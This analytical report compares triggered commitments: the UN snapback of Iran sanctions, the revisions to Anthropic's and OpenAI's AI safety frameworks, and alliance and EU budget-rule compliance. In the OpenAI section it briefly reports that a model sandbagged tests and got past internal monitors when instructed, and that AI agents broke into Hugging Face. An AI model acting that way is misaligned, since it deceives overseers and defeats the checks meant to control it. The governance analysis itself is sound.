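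The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed without any veto. The outcome still depended on the snapback procedure, which required a resolution to keep sanctions lifted rather than one to reimpose them. If the Europeans had needed a resolution to reimpose sanctions, the nine members that voted against the draft might have supported it, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and the resolution until 18 April 2026. An early Russian draft would also have barred the Council from dealing with the matter during the extension, which would have disabled the snapback. Russia and China dropped that clause, but the Western members still objected that Iran would get six more months without having to do anything. On 26 September every member voted as it had a week earlier, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt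 Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025).

The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT). They bar Iran from enriching uranium, restrict its arms trade, finance and shipping, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. The UN Secretariat put the sanctions list back online, and the EU restored its own suspended sanctions two days later.

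### Why Russia, China and Iran reject the result

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". China and Iran took the same position. According to Security Council Report, the three governments argued in a joint letter that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping national sanctions they had promised to lift. They also argued that the Europeans had not first exhausted the remedies in the deal.

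Iran's argument that the Europeans lacked standing builds on the failed American attempt to trigger snapback in 2020. A letter published by Iran's Foreign Ministry claims that the Council "confirmed" then that the United States lacked standing, and that the Europeans were in the same position. But the Council took no formal decision in 2020. The cases also differ, because the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal, while the Europeans had stayed in it and were accused by Iran of not meeting their obligations. If that accusation were enough to disqualify them, Iran could have blocked any complaint by accusing the complainant.

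Iran has a serious grievance, but paragraph 11 of the resolution makes no exception for non-performance that someone else provoked. It requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance, as Britain's representative pointed out before the first vote. The grievance does matter in judging who was to blame for the deal's collapse. The United States abandoned the deal first, and the Europeans never delivered the trade and investment Iran had expected from it. The deal also allowed a participant with an unresolved complaint to stop performing its own commitments, and Iran relied on this when it began exceeding the limits.

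Russia's complaint about the skipped steps is stronger, because the deal provided for the joint commission to hear a dispute before it went to the Council. The Europeans started that process in January 2020 but suspended it, and did not go through it again in 2025. Their best answer is that the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures and does not make them a condition for notifying the Council.

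The Iranian letter also argues that the two September votes showed a lack of consensus about the notification. That is true, but the negotiators had designed the snapback to work without consensus. NEI Magazine quotes a statement objecting that the UN Secretariat had no power to revive resolutions the Council had terminated. The Europeans can reply that the old resolutions applied again under the Council's own 2015 decision, not through any act of the Secretariat.

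China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) restates their position that Resolution 2231 ended that day, its original expiry date, and took the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda. Their *Letter dated 30 October 2025* (2025) records that they also told the IAEA that its mandate to report on Iran under the resolution had ended. Paragraph 9, however, cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. Each side's view of what happened in October therefore depends on whether it considers the notification of 28 August valid.

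France, Germany and the United Kingdom (2025) replied that the procedure was "followed to the letter" and cited Article 25 of the UN Charter, which requires member states to carry out the Council's decisions. The Europeans have the better reading of the resolution, and the Secretariat shares it, but the resolution gives no court the power to settle the question. If the Europeans are right, a state that ignores the sanctions is reneging. Russia and China deny that the duty to apply the sanctions ever came back, so they do not claim an escape from it.

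### The committee, the expert panel and enforcement

The snapback could change every UN member's legal obligations at a fixed minute, without anyone's consent. But governments still have to apply the sanctions by freezing bank accounts, searching cargo and refusing to sell arms. An automatic budget cut is easier to carry out because a government only has to withhold its own money.

Two bodies oversaw the sanctions of 2006 to 2010. A committee of all the Council's members, named after Resolution 1737, handled exemptions and kept the sanctions list, and a panel of independent experts investigated violations. Legally, both returned with the sanctions, but the committee's consensus rule returned too, so Russia and China could each block its decisions.

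Russia and China blocked most of the work of the Security Council committee overseeing the restored sanctions. By June 2026 the committee had held no meetings, and the Council had not agreed on a chair, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The committee did not approve an American proposal to update the sanctions list or the UN's eight nominees for the panel of experts. Russia and China also objected to the committee's reports to the Council. The committee did let 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze go through, but each time Russia and China wrote that they did not recognize the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

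Russia also tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee's work, in March and again in June. It lost both times because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The panel's mandate, however, lasted only a year, until 26 September 2026, and renewing it required an ordinary resolution, which can be vetoed. The United States proposed a one-year renewal, and Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026).

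| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected, so the sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal for six months? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected |
| 12 March 2026 | Discuss the sanctions committee? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Approved |
| 9 June 2026 | Discuss the sanctions committee? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Approved |
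| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed, so the panel ended |

The last three votes had the same tally, but only the panel's renewal was open to a veto. Under the terms negotiated in 2015, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, but the panel that monitored them still needed a vote to continue. The negotiators could have let the panel continue until the Council voted to end it. An AI agreement with a similar reversed vote could easily leave the same gap. The committee itself has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports, so it still exists, though it can do very little.

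The panel had expired without ever having a member. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran expert at a Washington research institute who favored strict enforcement, had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether the United States and Europe could recreate the panel. By that standard, the snapback failed. A fairer test would also count the governments that accept the sanctions and apply them through their own laws, as EU members do. Even so, a company or bank in a country that rejects the snapback has little reason to fear UN enforcement.

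There is some evidence of violations, mainly from the American government. VOA reported the government's position that Russia has repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and supplied it with attack helicopters in January 2026. Both kinds of deal would violate the restored resolutions. Russia does not accept that those resolutions apply, and there is no UN panel to check the allegations.

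It is also hard to tell how much the UN sanctions have hurt Iran, because American sanctions had already cut it off from much of world trade, and Israel and the United States went to war with it in February 2026. The United States later blockaded Iranian ports. China buys most of Iran's oil, but the UN resolutions never banned that trade, so China's continued purchases don't prove that it is violating them.

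The sanctions have not achieved their main purpose, which was to get Iran to limit its nuclear program and let inspectors verify it. In October 2026 Britain's ambassador told the UN General Assembly that the IAEA still could not verify the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Iran held about 441 kilograms enriched to 60% before the bombing in June 2025. Attacks on its nuclear sites gave Iran another reason to keep inspectors out, so the failure cannot be blamed on weak enforcement alone.

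Some governments have tried to fill the gap in monitoring. In June 2026 Liberia suggested that the UN Secretariat temporarily report on the sanctions (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). After the September veto the United States pushed for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). There is a precedent with North Korea. After Russia vetoed the UN panel on that country in March 2024, a group including the United States, Britain, France and Germany set up its own monitoring team. Such a team can publish its findings without Russian or Chinese approval, but it has no UN mandate, and governments that reject the sanctions can dismiss its reports as one-sided.

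## AI commitments that have already been tested

AI companies' if-then commitments leave every decision with the company that made the promise, whereas the Iran snapback took the decision away from the governments most likely to block it. The company tests its own models, decides whether one has crossed a capability threshold, judges whether its protections are good enough, and can rewrite the policy when it wants to. Two of these policies have now been tested. Anthropic narrowed one duty days before it took effect and later withdrew its promise to pause, which it had never had to keep. OpenAI slowed parts of its work in the summer of 2026, then declared that a model had reached the highest threshold in its policy and released the model two days later.

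### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. If a model was going to reach the next level before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would pause its development and deployment. According to GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

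The first version had a narrow escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Outsiders could probably have recognized such an event, much as lenders under the gold standard could recognize a war.

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to let itself lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Ordinary competition could meet the new condition, and Anthropic would judge which protections counted as equivalent. GovAI points out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, although many readers still took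 the pause to be binding.

The table lists the most relevant changes, drawn from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's online list of versions and GovAI's account.

| Date | Version | Main changes to the triggers, duties or ways out |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Promises a pause if protections fall behind capabilities, except in an extreme emergency |
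| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Broadens the exception to cover less careful rivals; turns one automatic trigger into a "checkpoint" for more testing |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds thresholds; drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the pause; makes future delays depend on competitors |
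| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Defines the AI research threshold more clearly; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

The 2024 version also followed a small breach. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days after the three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, saying the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. The explanation is believable, the three-day delay did no harm, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But Anthropic also set its own new deadline after missing the old one, which no finance minister could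 do alone in the EU's deficit procedure.

Anthropic was less open about the commitment it dropped in March 2025. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would know what to look for. The policy's changelog records that Anthropic dropped this commitment because it considered it needlessly complex. The summary on its website lists the new thresholds from the same update but not the dropped commitment.

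### The narrower security standard of May 2025

ASL-3 was the first level that required Anthropic to add costly new protections. One part, the security standard, was meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could use them to run the model without any of the company's restrictions.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4.

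Anthropic argued that the wider protection was unnecessary because the main danger at this level was that large numbers of people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's restrictions on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For the other threshold linked to ASL-3, which concerned AI that does AI research, the danger was mostly that the model would sabotage the company's work, which does not depend on theft.

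This reasoning is plausible, but it does not explain the timing. Anthropic could have made the same argument when it revised the list of attackers only seven months earlier. It changed the duty eight days before it took effect, so it appears to have adjusted the duty to fit what it had managed to build, though that would not make the change wrong on the merits.

The case therefore counts as a commitment that was rewritten and then performed. Anthropic deserves some credit for performing it, because it activated ASL-3 without being sure that the trigger had fired. A company looking for an excuse could have waited for firmer evidence. Anthropic considers ASL-3 a success because the standard made the company develop better ways to block dangerous requests. It kept the ASL-3 protections when it rewrote the rest of the policy.

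### Version 3.0 and the competitor clauses

In February 2026 Anthropic split the policy in two. One part lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The other lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic will argue for these measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop most theft by governments, which had been part of Anthropic's own plans for higher safety levels.

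Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, which it sets out in an appendix.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or soon will have, a highly capable model and no competitor will soon have one | Clear evidence | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
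| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Strong evidence | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model could, for instance, speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. The first two promises do not apply to models below that level.

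The appendix omits the situation that worried Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is as advanced as Anthropic. The company has not promised to delay in that situation, or when the evidence about its rivals is unclear, as it often will be because companies keep their unreleased models secret. This reverses the default in the 2024 text, which applied the strict protections unless Anthropic found that a rival was behaving worse. Now the weaker protections apply unless Anthropic finds that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are behaving well.

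To make up for this, Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If that case relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the board and the trustees have to approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a list of safety goals, which it says it will grade itself on but describes as something short of hard commitments. The policy requires outside experts to review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

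### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that defending model weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

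The company had hoped that crossing one of its thresholds would be a clear public warning that persuaded others to act. But the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real people took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments, meanwhile, had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety rules.

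Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. The company's own record suggests that this pressure was real. One threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

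Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic had rewritten the trigger just as it was becoming unable to tell whether the trigger had fired. But it had also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, much as the old duty would have required. It did so because it had promised such reports when it released the previous model, to avoid relying on a doubtful judgment about the threshold.

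Dropping the pause was also a rewriting of the commitment, not a use of its escape clause. The 2024 clause would have let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival behaved recklessly. But when Anthropic described the danger of pausing while others went on, the main ground for an exception, it conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and used the clause if the situation arose, but it removed the duty in advance.

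GovAI defends this choice. It thinks Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, retain the promise and later invoke the exception, or drop the promise openly. The second would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little to the risk created by others, even if they added a lot. GovAI prefers the third because it thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise that nobody will carry out.

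Repealing a commitment openly has a major advantage, since outsiders learn before the danger comes that they cannot rely on a pause. But the argument about temptation also applies to version 3.0, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its competitors' actions. It now has to publish the comparison and get the board's approval, which makes the temptation easier to see.

GovAI's researchers first reacted rather negatively but became more positive after studying the details. They value the risk reports, especially for models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also think the loss is smaller than it looks, because they never considered a pause likely. But they are seriously worried that a report calling the risk too high and then defending the release will cause less alarm than a broken promise to pause, which would attract public attention and perhaps regulators.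 They also worry that other companies may cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own policies without publishing more in return.

Some people had relied on the pause as a firm commitment, and Anthropic had not corrected them. The critics' strongest complaint is that these people now have less reason to believe the company's new promises, which it can change in the same way. GovAI adds that Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. The collective action problem that stops a company from pausing alone doesn't explain why it won't make these less demanding promises.

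The three later versions did not restore the pause. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but it already had that freedom, and outsiders cannot rely on Anthropic using it. The change in version 3.2 matters more, because the trustees no longer have to wait for management to order an outside review.

### What OpenAI promised at "Critical"

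OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected and important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

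At this threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development and after release. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

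The first duty is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI can end the halt by specifying a standard itself. In 2025 the framework described only the High standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but it did not promise to.

The framework also has an escape clause for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, particularly the duties to announce the change and remain safer than the rival. However, the clause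 has no time limit and does not require OpenAI to restore its earlier requirements if the rival improves its safeguards.

OpenAI's announcements in August and September 2026 did not invoke this clause. But under the framework, OpenAI also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

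### August and September 2026

The framework was tested when OpenAI concluded, on the evening of 6 August, that Astra (later released as GPT-6 Astra) might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this conclusion on its evaluations of the model and announced it the next day.

| Date | What OpenAI announced or did | What continued or stayed on hold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security requirements | Astra work that meets the requirements continues |
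| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and says that its largest planned run is still on hold | Smaller training runs and tests continue |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run | Some smaller experimental runs stay on hold |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release | The most advanced cybersecurity functions stay restricted to a small group of testers |
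| 3 September | It releases the model | The restrictions on those functions remain |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

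The two-week pause is weaker evidence that OpenAI kept its commitment than it first appears. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported it alongside the framework's commitment to pause at Critical. OpenAI's post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down: the evidence about Astra and a July security incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, OpenAI said it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. The pause was therefore at least partly a response to an accident, and OpenAI might have paused even without a framework.

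The measures of 7 August were a more direct response to the threshold, but they were not a full halt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting, while others had resumed or never stopped. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone increased the computing used by the monitored models by roughly 20%.

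OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it formally found that Astra was Critical. In the post announcing that finding, it also said the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never considered itself bound to halt work on a model it had declared Critical.

This order is defensible. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, as Anthropic had with ASL-3, and announced it within a day. If it had waited for proof before strengthening its security, the model would have been less secure in the intervening weeks. Under the framework, staff are supposed to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and a company that prepares well enough will have little left to halt when it formally finds that the model has crossed it.

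But the late finding also let OpenAI control when the strict duty began. While Astra was only possibly Critical, OpenAI could choose which tasks to stop, and it settled the question after finishing the protections it wanted. Under its monitoring rules, by contrast, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Applying the same rule to the threshold would have halted all further development of Astra on 7 August until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard.

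OpenAI performed its duty if its internal security requirements count as specifying that standard, because it stopped the work that did not meet them. If the framework called for a distinct Critical standard, comparable to the published one for High, OpenAI breached the duty by continuing to develop Astra without one. None of its posts between 7 August and 3 September set out such a standard. The wording doesn't require OpenAI to publish one, so performance is the more defensible classification, though only OpenAI can confirm that it performed the duty.

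### Who judged that the risk was low enough

Under the framework, a group of OpenAI's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may ask outside experts for advice but doesn't have to follow it. So OpenAI itself decided that the risk from Astra was "sufficiently" small, and it released the model two days after announcing this.

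The word "sufficiently" gives critics little to judge compliance against. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, objected to the same phrase in the High standard. Minimizing a risk sufficiently is the right goal for any model, so the phrase doesn't explain what a more dangerous model requires. In the EU's deficit procedure, ministers argued over whether France had taken "effective action". That term is also vague, but the Commission had published the size of the cut it expected.

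It is also unclear how strong the internal check was. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July, shortly before the Astra decisions, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

OpenAI did publish evidence against its own case. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security limits but harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade oversight, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. These results came from artificial tests, and OpenAI had not seen a general rise in such behavior. But they weaken one of the safeguards the release relied on. They also create a problem for any commitment triggered by a capability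 threshold, because a model that can hide its abilities can keep the trigger from firing.

The finding that Astra was Critical is easier to trust than the finding that it was safe enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts let Astra work on a well-protected browser and operating system without giving it any ideas, and that the model found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. Irregular, a security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical even though it could have used Irregular's result to argue that the model fell below the threshold.

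This is some evidence against the worry that companies will avoid declaring that they have reached their thresholds. It would be stronger if calling the model Critical had delayed OpenAI's work, but by 1 September the company had already built the safeguards and restarted the large run.

OpenAI released Astra before its program of embedded outside assessors began, so the assessors had no embedded role in that decision. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began examining the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside on 16 November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They may make the next decision easier to check.

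OpenAI has begun to change the rule it had just applied. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI said it wanted the framework to cover more of the training process, though a revision at that moment could also be a way to evade the rule. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Whether the revision tightens the rule will depend on whether the new text keeps the halt.

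The law gives outsiders a little more leverage. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain material changes within 30 days. Both companies meet such duties through documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) applies "relevant parts" of its approach in a Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. This separation lets them promise more in their voluntary policies than the law requires, but it also makes it uncertain whether a court would treat a broken voluntary promise, such as a failure to halt, as a violation.

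### The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI

Legal duties can also be rewritten before they apply. Under the EU's AI Act, strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. In May 2026, three months before the duties were due to start, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The missing standards were a real reason for delay, and fixed dates leave less room for argument than a condition that someone has to declare fulfilled. But companies that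 had prepared for 2026 got no benefit from doing so, and they have less reason to trust the new dates.

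## How often triggered obligations are honored

Two companies' policies and one postponed law are too little evidence to show how often triggered promises are kept, but military alliances have a much longer record. In a defense treaty, an attack on one member triggers the others' duty to help. Political scientists have compared such treaties with wars going back to 1816. Their estimates of how often allies kept their word range from under a quarter to three quarters, mostly because the studies counted different promises and years.

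### Alliances in wartime

The first two statistical studies of alliance reliability, both from 1980, found that allies honored their alliances in only 27% and 23% of cases, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for Norway's defense research institute. Both studies checked whether a state had joined its ally's war, but many treaties required less. Some promised only neutrality or consultation, and others covered only certain enemies or regions. The United States, for example, had limited its duties in SEATO, a Southeast Asian alliance, to communist aggression, so the alliance did not oblige it to defend Pakistan against India in 1971.

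Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared what states did with what each treaty required and found that allies kept 74.5% of their promises between 1816 and 1944. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found a rate of about 75% for treaties from the same period.

Leeds also tried to explain why states broke the remaining quarter of their commitments. Governments give things up to form alliances, so they should rarely sign one that they expect to break. Violations were more likely if a state's power or its way of making policy had changed since it signed. Major powers and nondemocratic states also broke more promises, which Leeds attributed to their losing less by reneging.

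Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 and found much lower rates, 50% for all types of alliance and 41% for defense alliances. Storm reports the number of cases in each period and the rate since 1945, which imply the following split for defense alliances.

| Period | Occasions that called for action | Honored | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
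| Whole period | 102 | 42 | 41% |

Both teams counted a promise as honored if the ally fought on its partner's side, or if it stayed neutral when it had promised only neutrality. They counted it as violated if the ally fought against its partner or failed to provide the military help it had promised. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a state as fighting only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. They included only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths within a year.

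The years after 1945 therefore explain much of the drop from 75% to 50%. But allies probably did not suddenly become four times less reliable. The coding rule fits the later period badly, because governments began to write vaguer treaties. Most American defense treaties with a single partner only require each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

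Storm's main example is the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The United States gave Taiwan air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply ships and landed artillery that could fire nuclear shells. China declared a ceasefire after six weeks, though it later resumed some shelling. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann coded the American promise as violated because the United States had not joined the fighting. Their rule codes a promise as violated even if help short of war persuades the attacker to stop.

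Other cases raise similar problems. When El Salvador and Honduras fought in 1969, the United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have helped one without fighting the other. The data count this as two American violations, one for each treaty involved. Because the attackers were not a state, the data leave out the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only ones for which NATO has invoked its mutual defense clause.

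With so few cases, small corrections also matter. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann coded the alliance of Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because their data did not show New Zealand taking part. Newer data show that it did, and correcting this one case raises the share of obligations honored since 1945 from 14% to 16%. Many of the cases are also related. A quarter of the entries on Storm's list since 1945 come from three wars between Israel and its neighbors. The Arab League appears seven times and is listed as a violator each time.

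The newest estimate is higher. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) used updated data and several coding rules, and found that allies had fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances triggered by wars over two centuries. They too found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traced that result to a few closely related cases. Two thirds is probably the best single figure for alliances, though it covers only those that an enemy chose to test.

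### Alliances that nobody tests

Enemies have good reason not to attack a country whose ally they expect to fight, so the most reliable alliances may never appear in the data. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are solid and would hold in 90% of wars, while the other 20 are weak and would hold in 30%. Enemies attack 5% of the solid alliances and 40% of the weak ones. That makes four solid alliances and eight weak ones, and allies can be expected to honor six of the twelve. A researcher would report a rate of 50%, although 78 of the 100 alliances could be expected to hold if all were attacked.

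More generally, let sᵢ be the share of alliances of type i, aᵢ the chance that an enemy attacks one and hᵢ the chance that the allies then honor it. The rate a researcher observes is

Σ sᵢaᵢhᵢ / Σ sᵢaᵢ,

while the rate for all alliances is Σ sᵢhᵢ. The two are equal if enemies are as likely to attack reliable alliances as unreliable ones.

By Storm's count, wars tested 53% of the defense alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. In the later period, wars tested five of the 19 American defense alliances, and NATO was not one of the five. The untested alliances tend to have more democratic members that trade more with each other, and these differences probably affect reliability.

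Researchers can't easily correct for this, because they would need to know what potential attackers believed. As *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (2019) points out, a state's perceived reliability can affect both who forms an alliance with it and whether an enemy attacks. Counting how often a state has let its allies down is a poor substitute for knowing those beliefs, since it ignores the circumstances of each case.

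The direction of the bias is also less certain than the example suggests. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, by Johnson and Wolford, found that unreliable alliances deter fewer disputes, but that the disputes they fail to deter are less likely to escalate. A state that doubts its ally may give in before a war starts, so some weak alliances are also missing from the data, which include only wars.

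In *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) argue that democracies have a reputation as better allies because they are concentrated in regions that have become peaceful, such as Western Europe, where few enemies test their promises. After accounting for the danger in a region, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. Allies abandon their commitments more often in more dangerous regions. Nieman and Gibler give the example of France, a democracy that abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938.

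This conflicts with Leeds's finding about nondemocratic states, but the two studies measured different things. The 2019 version by Gibler and Nieman used data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001, whereas Leeds examined what allies did once a war began. A government that cancels a treaty before a war lets its partner down but doesn't break a triggered obligation. The result is still bad news for anyone relying on a promise of help, because alliances formed to deter an attack were the least reliable.

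### Compliance with budget rules

Budget rules have a different selection problem from alliances, because statisticians publish every government's deficit each year, while an alliance promise is tested only when an enemy threatens a member. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares EU states' budgets with four rules, covering the deficit, debt, spending growth and the structural balance (adjusted for the business cycle). It ignores legal exceptions, so a state that validly used the general escape clause in 2020 can still count as noncompliant.

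EU states complied with fiscal rules slightly more than half the time between 1998 and 2021, averaged across countries, years and rules. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland complied in at least two thirds of cases, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied in a third or less. These figures include some hypothetical cases, in which a rule is applied to years before it existed or before the country joined the EU.

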